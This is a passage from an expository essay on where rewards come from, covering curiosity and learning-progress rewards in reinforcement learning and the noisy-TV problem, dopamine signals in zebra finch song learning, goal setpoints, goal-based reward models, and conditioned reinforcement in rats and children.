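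The theory covers only rewards tied to a regulated bodily variable. Some researchers have proposed setpoints for money or companionship, but Keramati and Gutkin leave social rewards and the appeal of novelty as open problems. For example, a well-fed rat exploring an empty maze isn't correcting any deficit in their formula.

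## Are curiosity and play rewarded differently from food and water?

Animals explore, play and practise even when doing so meets no bodily need. Barto describes hungry rats that explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, rats that crossed an electrified grid to reach a new place, and monkeys that pressed a bar to look out of a window. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work on mechanical puzzles for hours without food or any other external reward. In one experiment, monkeys learned to unlatch a complicated puzzle without mistakes just by handling it for many hours.

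These findings are hard to explain with Hull's drive-reduction theory, because solving a puzzle does not reduce a monkey's hunger or thirst.

### Could exploration be a learned taste?

A defender of Hull could reply that exploration is a secondary reward. An animal that explores will often find food, so it might come to enjoy exploring, much as a monkey can come to value a light that predicts juice. Harlow's monkeys would then have liked handling objects because doing so had once led to food.

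Most psychologists rejected the idea that exploring is rewarding because it has been paired with food, for reasons that Singh and colleagues summarize. Children start exploring very soon after birth, when they have had little opportunity to connect exploring with being fed. The chance to explore also keeps motivating animals without further pairing with food, whereas a secondary reward would lose its appeal.

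The evidence from infants is the stronger of the two because newborns have almost no history of being rewarded. Habits that were rewarded only now and then can last long after the rewards stop, so an animal that had found food only irregularly might keep exploring for that reason alone. A more decisive test would be to raise animals whose food never depended on exploring and see whether they explored anyway.

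Both sides agreed that exploration is useful because it helps an animal find food and escape routes. They disagreed about whether each animal learns to value exploring during its life or inherits that preference from ancestors that benefited from exploring. The evidence favours inheritance, which makes exploration a primary reward like food.

Some researchers responded by adding a manipulation drive, an activity drive and a curiosity drive to Hull's list. The psychologist Robert White objected in 1959 that these were not drives in Hull's sense, because they correspond to no shortage in the body and no event ends them the way a meal ends hunger. Animals also seek out things that arouse their curiosity, but they don't seek out hunger. White suggested that exploring, playing and handling objects all serve *competence*, the ability to deal effectively with one's surroundings, and that animals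 have a general motive to acquire it. They would act on this motive in the "spare waking time between episodes of homeostatic crisis".

### What makes something interesting?

An animal can't explore everything, so a theory of curiosity has to explain what attracts it. Barto describes a 1957 experiment in which William Dember, Robert Earl and Noel Paradise put rats in a figure-eight runway. The walls of one loop had horizontal stripes, which looked nearly constant to a running rat, and the walls of the other had vertical stripes, which produced a changing pattern. Rats that first preferred the horizontal stripes later spent most of their time with the vertical ones, but rats that first preferred the vertical stripes rarely switched. When the choice was between plain walls and horizontal stripes, the rats moved towards the horizontal stripes, so the effect did not depend on the direction of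 the lines.

Dember and Earl proposed that animals prefer things slightly more complex than they are used to. Familiar things bore them and very complex ones confuse or frighten them. As an animal learns, challenging things become familiar, and it starts to prefer more complex ones.

### Novelty, surprise and progress

Computer scientists have turned such ideas into reward functions. Most of them use one of three quantities, which an agent can calculate from its own experience:

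- *Novelty*: the agent gets more reward for states it has seldom visited. A simple formula is r = 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s, including the current one. The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1.
- *Prediction error*: the agent predicts its next observation, and its reward is the size of its mistake. If it predicts ô and observes o, then r = (o − ô)², averaged over all the parts of the observation, such as the pixels of an image.
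- *Learning progress*: the reward is the improvement in the agent's predictions, r = (error before learning) − (error after learning). The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward of this type in 1991. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, stress that such an agent earns nothing for being right, only for becoming more accurate.

Novelty is easy to confuse with surprise, or prediction error. If you know that a door leads to a room you have never entered, the room is novel, but finding it there is no surprise. After thousands of coin tosses, you still can't predict the next one, even though heads and tails are both familiar. In an experiment in *Novelty is not surprise*, people made a series of choices to find a rewarding state, and novelty-seeking explained their behaviour better than surprise-seeking did.

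### The noisy television

Prediction error is a seriously flawed reward because some things stay unpredictable forever. The standard example is a television showing random noise. *End-to-End Autonomous Exploration with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Intrinsic Motivation* tested this by placing a screen in a simulated maze. At every step, the screen showed a new 21-by-21-pixel image, with each pixel's brightness set randomly from 0 to 255.

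If a screen in the maze shows random noise, an agent can do no better than predict the average brightness, 127.5, for every pixel. Its squared error will still average about 5,461 per pixel, however long it watches. The error for a plain wall soon falls to nearly zero, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors gets more reward from watching the screen than from looking at the rest of the maze. In the experiment, exploration stalled when an agent with this reward learned from scratch.

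A novelty reward can fail in the same way if it treats each image as a separate state, because a random image almost never repeats. It works better if the agent counts its visits to each place, because it then soon stops getting a reward for watching television from the same spot.

Learning progress avoids the trap for a different reason. Suppose the agent at first predicts that every pixel will be black, with a brightness of 0. Its average squared error is about 21,718, which falls to 5,461 once it learns to predict 127.5. The agent earns a reward for this improvement, but the error can't fall any further, so after that it earns nothing on average from watching the television. It also earns nothing from watching a wall it can already predict perfectly. It earns the most where it is still improving, which is typically on things of intermediate difficulty, much like the rats in the runway.

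In practice, progress is hard to measure. An agent can't see the same random image before and after learning, and comparing its errors on two different images mixes real improvement with luck. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, deal with this by giving the agent two neural networks:

1. The first network predicts the next observation, and the agent records the logarithm of its error.
2. The second network learns how large an error the *previous* version of the first network would be expected to make in the same situation.
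3. The reward is the expected earlier error minus the current error, both as logarithms.
4. After a fixed number of steps, both networks learn from the recent data, and the cycle repeats.

Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that this reward is at least proportional to the information gained, and zero when the agent gains none. In their tests, agents with this reward explored more of a three-dimensional maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents with other curiosity rewards.

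Rewarding learning progress also causes difficulty when predictions get worse. If someone changes the rules of a familiar game, a player's errors rise and progress turns negative, so the formula penalizes playing the game just when there is something new to learn. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, recommend rewarding the size of the change in errors, whether they rise or fall. They cite an experiment in which people made exploratory choices about 5 percent of the time in a stable task, but 40 percent of the time three or four trials after the task changed.

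Their remedy, rewarding absolute changes in success rate, brings back some of the television problem. If someone guesses the results of 15 coin tosses, their success rates in the first and second halves will differ by about 20 percentage points on average, purely by chance. These differences would cancel out over time if falls counted as negative, but they add up when rises and falls both count as progress. The agent therefore needs to average over many attempts before it can recognize noise.

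### Do people seek learning progress?

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested whether people choose what to study in this way. In an online game, 382 people guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked, and then learned whether they were right. There were four families of monsters. In the easiest, the monsters differed in one feature, such as the size of a flame, and that feature determined which food they liked. In the second, the monsters differed in two features, but only one mattered. In the third, the preferred food depended on a combination of two features. In the fourth, the preferred food was random, so nobody could learn to predict it.

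After 15 practice trials with each family, the participants played 250 more trials, choosing a family each time. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 could choose whatever they liked. Everyone received one dollar regardless of performance.

People with no assigned goal spent 33 percent of their time on the easiest family and 23 percent on the random one, which could not be learned. People preparing for a test spent 21 percent on the easiest family and wasted 37 percent on the random one. Even so, 88 of the 196 people preparing for a test mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 people with no assigned goal.

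To explain the choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family a value,

U = w₁ × (recent success rate) + w₂ × (recent learning progress),

and assumed that people were more likely to choose families with higher values. They measured success over a person's last 15 attempts at a family, and progress as the difference between the earlier and later parts of those attempts. They then estimated the two weights for each person. The formula with both terms fitted better than one with either term alone for 71 percent of the people with an assigned goal and 74 percent of those without.

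This is good evidence that progress influences what people choose, but not that everyone seeks it. On a normalized scale, the average weight on progress was only 0.08 in the group without a goal and 0.06 in the group with one, with standard deviations of about 0.64. A substantial share of people must therefore have had negative weights, meaning that progress made them less likely to choose a family.

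Of the people whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64 percent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 percent of those who mainly preferred whatever they were getting wrong. The second group did worse partly because they spent more time on the random family. The researchers identified these groups from the participants' own choices, so some other difference between the groups might explain part of the gap.

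Later experiments suggest that learning progress and novelty both motivate exploration. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) found that adults stayed longer in an environment while they were making progress there, and that novelty also affected where they went next. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), the same team found both preferences in 102 young children playing a touchscreen game. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that people searching for money explored too much, because new parts of the environment attracted them even when exploring didn't help.

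### A bird that marks its own work

Curiosity rewards depend on what an agent already knows. Young zebra finches seem to have a different reward that also depends on memory. A young male memorizes an adult tutor's song, usually by 35 days old, and then practises until he can copy it. According to Duke University School of Medicine's *How songbirds learn to sing, one brain connection at a time*, he practises tens or even hundreds of thousands of times without coaching or rewards. *Correctness is its own reward* argues that a learner like this must build an internal reward function by comparing what it hears with what it wants to hear.

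In *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023) made a bird hear mistakes it hadn't made. They sometimes played a 50-millisecond burst of song-like sound over one syllable of its song, and measured dopamine in Area X, a part of the brain specialized for singing. When the bird was alone, dopamine fell after a distorted syllable. When the syllable was undistorted, dopamine rose at the moment the distortion might have come. Dopamine neurons in monkeys respond similarly when expected juice is missing or juice arrives unexpectedly, but the bird received no food or drink for singing well.

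Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, studied the mistakes that young birds make naturally. They recorded six males between the ages of 61 and 100 days and measured how close each attempt at a syllable came to the version the bird would sing as an adult. For nearly every syllable, dopamine rose after attempts that were closer than the average of the previous 11 and fell after attempts that were further away. This matches a prediction error,

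δ = (quality of this attempt) − (quality expected from recent attempts),

so the same attempt could raise dopamine in a beginner and lower it in a more accomplished singer. The dopamine signal also predicted how the song would change. Over the next few hundred attempts, the song moved towards versions that had come with more dopamine.

Judging a young bird's attempts by its own adult song is a little circular. If dopamine reinforced arbitrary sounds, the song would drift towards those sounds, and attempts that resembled the final song would still have come with more dopamine. But Kasdin and colleagues also found higher dopamine when an attempt included a sound from the tutor's song that the bird was just starting to add to its own, which suggests that the bird was comparing itself with its tutor. A separate study of young finches, *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*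 (Qi, Schreiner and colleagues, 2025), found that song learning requires both dopamine and another chemical messenger, acetylcholine, but that only dopamine tracks the quality of the song.

Kasdin and colleagues didn't manipulate dopamine, so their recordings can't show that it caused the learning, but other experiments make a causal role likely. When researchers activated dopamine inputs to Area X during high-pitched versions of a syllable, adult birds began to sing that syllable at a higher pitch. Young birds with depleted dopamine in Area X copied their tutors poorly, according to the review *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds*. In *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) inhibited dopamine signalling at the start of adult birds' song sequences, and the songs gradually deteriorated.

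The comparison may involve an area called AIV, which receives signals from hearing areas and sends signals to the region where dopamine neurons originate. In *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014) found that damage to AIV impaired song learning. They also found that AIV neurons responded to disruptive sounds while the bird was singing but not when it was silent.

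Different finches have different tutors, so evolution can't have built any particular tutor's song into the reward function. But it could have built in a tendency to memorize a tutor's song and a reward for matching it. A finch would then inherit the rule for generating the reward and learn from its tutor which song to match.

### A difference of degree or of kind?

Singh and colleagues argue that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour is connected to reproductive success. Eating and sex are connected to it fairly directly, though even sex doesn't guarantee it. The connection from play or exploration is longer and less certain. A finch, for example, gets no outside payoff while it practises its song, but the song will later help it attract a mate. Singh and colleagues therefore place all primary rewards on a continuum, with no sharp boundary between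 the two types.

Barto compares the distinction between the two kinds of reward to that between basic and applied research. Basic research often proves useful, but only later and in ways that are hard to foresee. It may be impossible to tell from a single day's work in a laboratory which type is going on.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan define intrinsic reward differently in their 2007 typology of computational models. They call a reward intrinsic if it depends on relations between pieces of information, whatever the information is about. A reward for sugar is extrinsic because it depends on the sugar. Intrinsic rewards include *knowledge-based* rewards, which depend on how an agent's observations compare with what it knows or expects, and *competence-based* rewards, which depend on how well the agent achieves goals it has set for itself. Rewards for novelty, prediction error and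 learning progress are all knowledge-based.

The two definitions can conflict. In the Boxes experiment, the best reward functions favoured half-open boxes, and Singh and colleagues treated the resulting play as intrinsically motivated because it contributed only indirectly to eating. But the reward was for a specific state of a box, however often the agent had seen it, so it is closer to a taste for sugar than to curiosity under Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition.

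The definitions are compatible, because one concerns why a reward evolved and the other how an agent calculates it. Barto also suggests that they often agree because every generation inherits a brain that remembers and predicts, so evolution can attach rewards to the state of an animal's knowledge. These rewards will be useful in many environments, even though their benefits are indirect.

Psychologists who follow Edward Deci and Richard Ryan put more weight on a person's experience. In their self-determination theory, intrinsic motivation depends on feeling competent and on *autonomy*, the sense that one's actions are one's own. Suppose two children practise the same piano piece, one out of interest and the other because a parent insists. If the practice contributes equally to each child's eventual reproductive success, the evolutionary continuum doesn't distinguish them, but self-determination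 theory does. As Ten and colleagues point out, self-determination theory also describes a continuum between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation. But that continuum is based on how far people have made a goal their own, not how directly the goal contributes to fitness.

Researchers also disagree about what curiosity is for. Schmidhuber treats better prediction as its purpose, and control of the environment as a result. Barto, influenced by White, thinks control came first in the evolution of cognition, and that prediction matters because it helps with control. We can't control the weather, for example, but a forecast tells us whether to carry an umbrella. Experimenters could compare these views by offering people one activity whose outcomes they can learn to predict but not influence, and another whose outcomes they can learn to influence. The monster game can't distinguish between the two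 views, because predicting correctly was the only skill involved.

Animals' choices so far suggest that they can weigh curiosity and play against food and water. Rats accept pain to explore, and people give up time or money for novelty. The two types of reward also involve overlapping brain activity. *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* found that a bonus for novel options affected activity in the ventral striatum, which also responds to prediction errors about ordinary rewards. Songbirds need the same group of dopamine neurons to copy a tutor and, as adults, to learn from external reinforcement.

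However, the pathways are not identical. Roeser and colleagues found dopamine responses to water in both brain areas they recorded, but clear responses to song errors appeared in all 19 recordings from Area X and only 2 of 9 from the other area. Even Area X did more than judge song. When a male sang to a female, dopamine responses in Area X to water and song errors shrank, and her calls during his song produced strong responses instead.

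These results mainly concern how the brain learns from rewards and chooses between them. Food and curiosity could share the systems that do this, even if different systems generate their reward signals. The strongest evidence for a difference in kind would be if damage to one system removed the appeal of exploring, playing and practising but left food, water and sex rewarding, and damage elsewhere did the reverse. Damage that affected only song would not be enough, because a circuit for judging song may be as specialized as one for detecting salt.

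## How do people come to value things evolution did not specify?

A program learning the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* receives every change in the score as a reward, through a dedicated input. A person playing just sees the score on the screen, and it works as a reward only if the person cares about it. Most of life has no score. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?* (2019), point out that rewards and punishments reach us as sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace. An animal has to infer what these are worth, because no outside source provides their value. They call this the "reward paradox".

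Evolution can build the value of food and water into the nervous system, but this can't explain everything people value. A committed vegetarian may be hungry and still not want a hamburger, and natural selection can't have favoured wanting to become a lawyer.

### Goals as setpoints

Juechems and Summerfield propose that people learn new setpoints, which work like the body's setpoints for water or warmth. A person might keep track of financial stability, moral worth and professional status alongside hunger and thirst. Each has a current level and a desired level, and the reward for an action is how much it narrows the overall gap, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory of drive. Someone who has $2,000 in savings and wants $10,000 is rewarded for saving another $1,000, which shrinks the gap from $8,000 to $7,000. If they wanted only $2,000, saving more would bring no such reward.

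Large decisions are also more manageable under this proposal. A student who chose a career by ordinary planning would have to imagine a vast number of possible futures and compare the total reward in each. Juechems and Summerfield think it more likely that the student first adopts a goal, such as becoming a lawyer, and then looks for steps toward it, such as getting into law school, doing well in exams, and staying in tonight to study.

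Juechems and Summerfield draw some of their evidence from how people treat money. They cite a 1997 study of New York cab drivers, who tended to work until they had earned a fixed amount and then go home, even when customers were plentiful. That amount looks like a setpoint for one day's income, since the driver starts from zero again the next morning. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that growing richer doesn't always blunt the desire for more.

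In an experiment that Juechems and others published in 2019, people stocked a virtual zoo by choosing between offers of lions and elephants. Their earnings depended on the number of whichever animal they had fewer of, so someone with two lions and six elephants earned 2 units and could earn more only by adding lions. The participants gave about equal weight to the size of the offers and to the current imbalance. Activity in one part of the frontal cortex rose with the imbalance, and activity in another reflected how much a choice reduced it, regardless of the total number of animals. The brain can evidently track the distance to a target unrelated to the body. But the payment rule made balance the best policy, so the experiment doesn't show that people set such targets for themselves.

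A gambling experiment is more suggestive on that point. Each gamble was independent, so past winnings were irrelevant to the choice, and the experimenters didn't display the running total or ask participants to track it. Activity near the front of the cortex still tracked the total. People would need such a record to compare their current wealth with a desired level, but having one doesn't prove that they do.

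It is harder to explain where the setpoints come from. Juechems and Summerfield admit that their answer risks being circular. If people choose goals for the reward they will bring, and reward is progress towards a goal, neither explains the other. They suggest that some goals begin as means to simpler ones, that others come from friends and advertising, and that the process is partly arbitrary, but they say they do not know how people arrive at goals.

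The formula has a related problem. The saver who is $8,000 short could also decide that $9,000 is enough, which would cut the shortfall by $1,000. If that counted as a reward, the easiest way to collect reward would be to want only what one already has. So something other than distance must control when a goal changes.

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, accept the circularity and try to use it. They treat choosing a goal as a decision like any other, based on what the person expects the goal to bring. Reaching a goal is rewarding, which raises the goal's value and makes the person more likely to choose it again. They suggest that this loop could help explain how people develop lasting interests, and also how a drug user comes to pursue the drug above everything else. The loop does not explain how a goal starts. For that, they turn to innate needs, predictions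 about what a goal will lead to, other people's example, and undirected exploration, such as considering medicine "just because".

### Does reaching a goal work as a reward?

Several findings suggest that a person's goals affect what they find rewarding, however those goals arise. When people are asked to choose the best item from a set, they decide faster if the items are valuable, but when asked to choose the worst, they decide more slowly if the items are valuable. The items' fit with the task therefore matters as well as their value. In another experiment that Molinaro and Collins describe, people learned from new, otherwise neutral outcomes as soon as those outcomes counted as reaching a goal, even though the outcomes had never been paired with food or money.

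Molinaro and Collins (2023) studied this effect mathematically in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, through a mistake people make when learning by trial and error. In one set of experiments, 800 people learned about pairs of symbols. In some pairs, the better symbol gave 10 points three times out of four, and the worse one gave 10 points one time in four. Other pairs had the same odds but gave only 1 point. People then chose between the worse symbol from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better symbol from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. They chose the more valuable symbol only 42 percent of the time.

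The standard explanation, *range adaptation*, is that people rescale each outcome to fit the range of outcomes in its original setting:

rescaled reward = (r − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Rescaling turns both 10 points in one pair and 1 point in the other into 1, so the two symbols in each pair seem to be worth 0.25 and 0.75. This would make good use of a limited signal, as the moving reference point does in Rayo and Becker's theory.

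Molinaro and Collins propose instead that people add a reward for reaching their goal:

reward = ω × g + (1 − ω) × r.

Here r is the payoff, and g is 1 if the person got the best outcome available and 0 otherwise. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much the goal matters compared with the payoff. In the model, reaching the goal is worth as much as the largest possible payoff.

The two explanations usually predict the same choices, so Molinaro and Collins designed an experiment to separate them. Fifty people learned about two sets of three symbols. In each set, the symbols were worth about 14, 50 and 86 points. Sometimes all three symbols in a set were available, and sometimes only two. In pairs, the middle symbol always appeared with the low symbol in set A and with the high symbol in set B.

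Under the range explanation, both middle symbols are worth (50 − 14) / (86 − 14) = 0.5. Under the goal explanation, their values differ. Suppose ω is 0.5 and 86 points count as 1, so 50 points count as 0.58. Choosing A's middle symbol over the low one reaches the goal and gives a reward of 0.5 + 0.29 = 0.79. Choosing B's middle symbol over the high one misses the goal and gives a reward of 0.29.

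When the experimenters later offered the two middle symbols together, people chose A's symbol 76 percent of the time. They estimated that it had paid about 56 points and the other 39, though both had paid 50. The preference appeared again in a second group of 55 people and in a control experiment.

The table shows the estimated share of participants whose choices each explanation described best. Other models accounted for the rest.

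| Data | People | Goal reward | Range adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight earlier experiments with gains | 800 | 34% | 19% |
| Earlier experiments with gains and losses | 60 | 45% | 52% |
| Earlier experiment with gains and losses, including patients with schizophrenia | 75 | 50% | 39% |
| New experiment | 50 | 83% | 9% |

In the largest data set, the estimated weight on the goal was higher for people who could also see what the other symbol would have given them (0.60) than for those who couldn't (0.53). This makes sense if the extra reward depends on people knowing whether they chose the best option.

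The new experiment is good evidence against range adaptation if people compared each outcome with its whole set. If they treated each pair as a separate setting, range adaptation would also predict the preference they showed. Molinaro and Collins tried to rule this out in the control experiment by leaving the third symbol and its payoff in view when it was unavailable. But people may also judge an outcome by its rank among all those they have seen. They saw the low symbol more often than the high one in set A, and less often in set B, so 50 points ranked higher in A. Ranking would therefore favour A's middle symbol too, without any reward for reaching a goal. Molinaro and Collins mention an explanation based on rank but leave the comparison to later work.

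They also assumed that everyone had the same goal, choosing the best available symbol. Participants may also have had other goals, such as finishing quickly or picking attractive symbols. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a goal affects reward than of where unusual goals come from.

### The games people invent

People can adopt goals that nobody has pursued before. Gareth Wild, for example, set out to park in every space in a supermarket car park. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) represents goals like this as small computer programs that score a record of what a person did. A program for throwing balls into a bin might add a point whenever the record shows the person holding a ball, then the ball flying through the air, then the ball at rest in the bin. Such a program is a reward function that depends on a sequence of events rather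 than on a single state.

To collect goals, Davidson and colleagues showed people a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a one-player game with a score. They translated the 98 games by hand into a special programming language. Every program specifies what the player has to do and how to score it, and some also specify how to prepare the room or when the game ends.

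The translated games shared many components. The five most common, such as holding an object, accounted for 47.5 percent of all component uses, but 63 of the 126 different components appeared only once. The games also reflected common sense about objects. People mostly threw balls and stacked blocks. A few games involved throwing blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls.

Davidson and colleagues then built a model that invents games of its own:

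1. The model describes each program by 89 features, such as its length and whether its parts relate to one another.
2. It makes damaged copies of the human games by replacing parts at random, and learns to weight the features so that the originals score higher than the damaged copies.
3. It repeatedly alters a game from its collection, and keeps the new version if it is of a type not yet in the collection or scores higher than the existing game of that type.

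A hundred people rated games created by humans and by a computer model, without knowing which were which. When the model's games were of a type that people had also invented, their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the human games on any of seven qualities, including fun, creativity and resemblance to a human game. Raters found the model's new types of game harder to understand and less fun to play than the human games. Some of the new types combined sensible parts that had little to do with each other, such as throwing a golf ball and placing blocks.

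The study shows how a limited set of parts can be combined into an enormous variety of reward functions. If people's minds work in a similar way, evolution only needed to supply the ability to combine such parts and to care about the result. But the programs describe the games, so they don't show that people's brains store goals in this form. And because the experimenters asked participants to invent games, the study doesn't explain why someone would take up such a goal unprompted and pursue it for years.

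### When a means becomes an end

In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2025) asks whether ordinary learning can give people new goals by turning something that was neutral into an end, something valued for itself. Someone who opens the fridge to get chocolate values the chocolate as an end and opening the fridge only as a means. If the chocolate ran out, they would have no reason to open the fridge.

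The most direct evidence comes from *conditioned reinforcement*, in which an animal works for a secondary reward, such as a light that used to come before food. In a typical test, rats repeatedly press a lever to turn on the light, even though no food follows. They might want the light itself or still be hoping for food.

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, separated these possibilities. According to Rigoli, the experiment had three stages:

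1. The rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water.
2. The experimenters gave them sugar water along with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill and turns them against whatever they have just consumed.
3. The rats could press a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water.

If the rats had been pressing the lever only to get sugar water, they should have stopped, because they no longer wanted any. They kept pressing, so they must have been seeking the cue at least partly for its own sake.

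A simple version of the prediction-error update shows how that could happen. After each appearance of the cue, its value V changes by

new V = V + α × (R − V),

where R is the reward that follows. If α is 0.2 and the sugar water is worth 1, ten pairings raise V from 0 to 0.89. When the rats later drink sugar water and fall ill, the cue is absent, so V stays at 0.89. A rat that valued the cue only by thinking ahead to the sugar water would lower its estimate at once. Researchers call V a *cached* value because the animal stores it instead of working it out afresh.

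In *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, Burke, Franz and colleagues found a similar result in 11 rats. They used lithium chloride to make some of the rats ill after eating the pellets that the cue had predicted, until those rats refused the pellets. The others received the pellets and the lithium chloride on different days. The rats worked more for the cue than for a control cue, and turning them against the pellets made no significant difference. The cue clearly kept some of its value, but with so few rats, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss.

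Burke and colleagues also showed that a cue can be attractive because of the particular food it predicts. They played a sound together with a light that already predicted one flavour of pellet, then gave the rats a different flavour that they liked equally well. The rats already expected something just as good, so the sound could gain little general value, but it did predict the new flavour. Five rats trained in this way still worked to hear the sound. An animal can therefore pursue a cue as a goal in itself while also valuing it for the food it predicts.

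A cue's value may depend less on the original reward as the cue gets further from it. In a 1980 experiment, animals learned that a light predicted food and then that a tone predicted the light. After the food lost its appeal, they stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. Rigoli takes this to show that the tone had become valuable independently of the food. However, the experiment measured responses such as salivation, and nobody has tested whether animals would work to hear the tone after the food has lost its appeal.

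A cue is useful only if it leads to something else, but Rigoli suggests that the tendency to value cues for themselves evolved because it makes planning easier. An animal with four options at each of ten steps has 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences to consider. If it has learned to value a landmark halfway, it can plan five steps to the landmark and then five more, considering 1,024 sequences each time. The drawback is that the animal may keep seeking the landmark after it has stopped leading anywhere useful. Like a built-in reward for drinking or exploring, valuing a cue for itself helps only an agent with limited ability to plan or learn.

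### Taking over what other people seek

People seem to get many of their ends from others. In some cases the process is the same as for the rats. If parents reward a child with cake for passing exams, passing may become an end. Children also learn by watching. In a 1963 experiment, Albert Bandura and colleagues found that children who had seen someone rewarded for attacking a doll were more likely to attack it themselves, while those who had seen the person punished were less likely to. Rigoli points out that these children may have learned only what attacking the doll leads to, which is knowledge about means.

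But children also copied the attacks in an earlier experiment in which nobody rewarded or punished the person they watched. Psychologists usually explain such copying as an automatic tendency to repeat movements or as a way of bonding. Neither explanation fits well when a child who is alone copies another person's aim rather than the exact movements. For these cases, Rigoli proposes *imitative incentive learning*, in which the child works out what the other person wants and adopts it as an end.

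The evidence that people acquire new goals from others is weaker than the evidence for conditioned reinforcement. In a 2004 study of *goal contagion*, people who read about someone trying to earn money then pursued money more themselves, but only if they already cared about it. The story seems to have activated an existing goal. Molinaro and Collins cite goal contagion as a sign that many goals come from other people, but on Rigoli's reading it can't show that people acquire new ones. A later analysis of many such studies found the evidence for contagion inconclusive.

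Other experiments have different weaknesses. In one, people made choices about money for a partner and saw after each choice what the partner would have preferred. Their own preferences moved towards the partner's, but the feedback may have worked as approval or disapproval. Another team removed the feedback and let people watch someone choose between two symbols that paid money. The watchers came to favour the symbol the other person had chosen, but they might have taken that choice as a clue about which symbol paid more.

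Rigoli's best evidence comes from an experiment with plastic discs. Children aged three to five received a disc for each correct answer in a task, but the discs did not improve their performance. The children then watched other children receive discs but couldn't see what the others did to get them. Afterwards, discs did improve the watching children's performance on another task. These children had received no reward while watching, and no one had exchanged the discs for anything else, so Rigoli concludes that the children had come to value the discs as ends in themselves.

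That conclusion may be too strong, because a child who sees others receiving discs might suspect the discs are useful, or might want to be like the other children. The experiment shows that watching others receive a worthless object can make it effective as a reward, but not whether the child wants the disc itself.

Rigoli suggests that adopting other people's ends evolved because it lets people benefit fully from social learning and makes cooperation easier. People who want the same thing may benefit from working together to get it. This is plausible for an end that everyone can share, such as building a bridge. But two children who want the same disc are more likely to become rivals, so whether adopting others' ends helps cooperation depends on which ends people adopt.

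### Has the reward function changed?

In reinforcement learning terms, the rats in the devaluation experiment may have had the same reward function throughout. It could have rewarded only sugar water, while the value function contained an outdated estimate of the cue's value. That estimate alone could reinforce pressing the lever.

Rigoli considers the objection that cached values do not belong in the reward function and finds it too strict. If a reward function can be learned, its values must come from somewhere, and a cached value belongs to the cue itself, whatever has happened to the food. The dispute is partly about words, since both sides agree that the rats sought a cue that led to nothing they wanted, but the two readings suggest different experiments.

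One test is to keep presenting the cue without food. An outdated estimate of the cue's value should then correct itself. In the equation above, ten such presentations would reduce V from 0.89 to about 0.1. A change in the reward function should persist without food. Cues do lose their power to motivate in these conditions, which favours the explanation that the estimate was outdated. But the loss may not be permanent. In simpler conditioning experiments, a response that has faded often returns in a different place or after some time. It is unknown whether this also happens when animals work for a cue.

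Another experiment would test whether animals treat the cue as an end when they plan. Rigoli claims that cached values enter the reward function used for planning. A lever-pressing test would not settle this, because an animal could learn to press a lever by trial and error, without planning. The new experiment would give rats an aversion to the food, move the cue to a new part of a familiar maze, and observe whether they immediately took the shortest route to it.

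Adopted goals raise a similar problem. Suppose people inherit a single rule, that progress towards one's current goal is rewarding. Someone who takes up mountaineering then has a new goal but the same reward function, just as a rat's reward function stays the same when it becomes hungry. Young zebra finches may be a simple example, since they probably inherit a rule for matching songs and learn which song to match. Rigoli classifies rewards differently, suggesting that even a new toy's appeal could count as acquired because it depends on the child's experience. On either view, evolution could have shaped how people come to value things without specifying which things they value.

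The goal may also be only a means to something else. A child may collect discs, and an adult may train for a marathon, to win other people's approval. Very young children in every culture studied seek to bond and cooperate with adults, so a basic social reward is a serious alternative explanation. Rigoli raises the same doubt about instructions, because no experiment has shown that people who are told to pursue something neutral come to want it for itself.

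Parkinson and colleagues' method for food could be adapted to approval. Experimenters could teach children that the discs couldn't be exchanged for anything and that nobody would find out how many they had, then let them earn discs in private. If the children stopped trying, the discs had been a means to something else. If they continued, they were not hoping for approval now, though they could still be responding to a value stored from past approval. To rule that out, experimenters would have to use an object that nobody had ever praised the children for obtaining. The discs in the original experiment may have met this condition, but that experiment did not remove the prospect of approval.

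### From cues to principles

A light or a plastic disc is very different from generosity or respect for tradition. Money might seem to fall between them, because it leads to many different rewards. The psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested that a cue becomes especially valuable when it has come before several kinds of reward. Juechems and Summerfield cite a 1958 experiment in which a cue paired with both food and water gained more value than one paired with either alone, but Rigoli considers the support for Skinner's idea modest at best. Rigoli suggests that a cue gains more value by predicting a reward in many different settings, but this idea still needs a systematic test.

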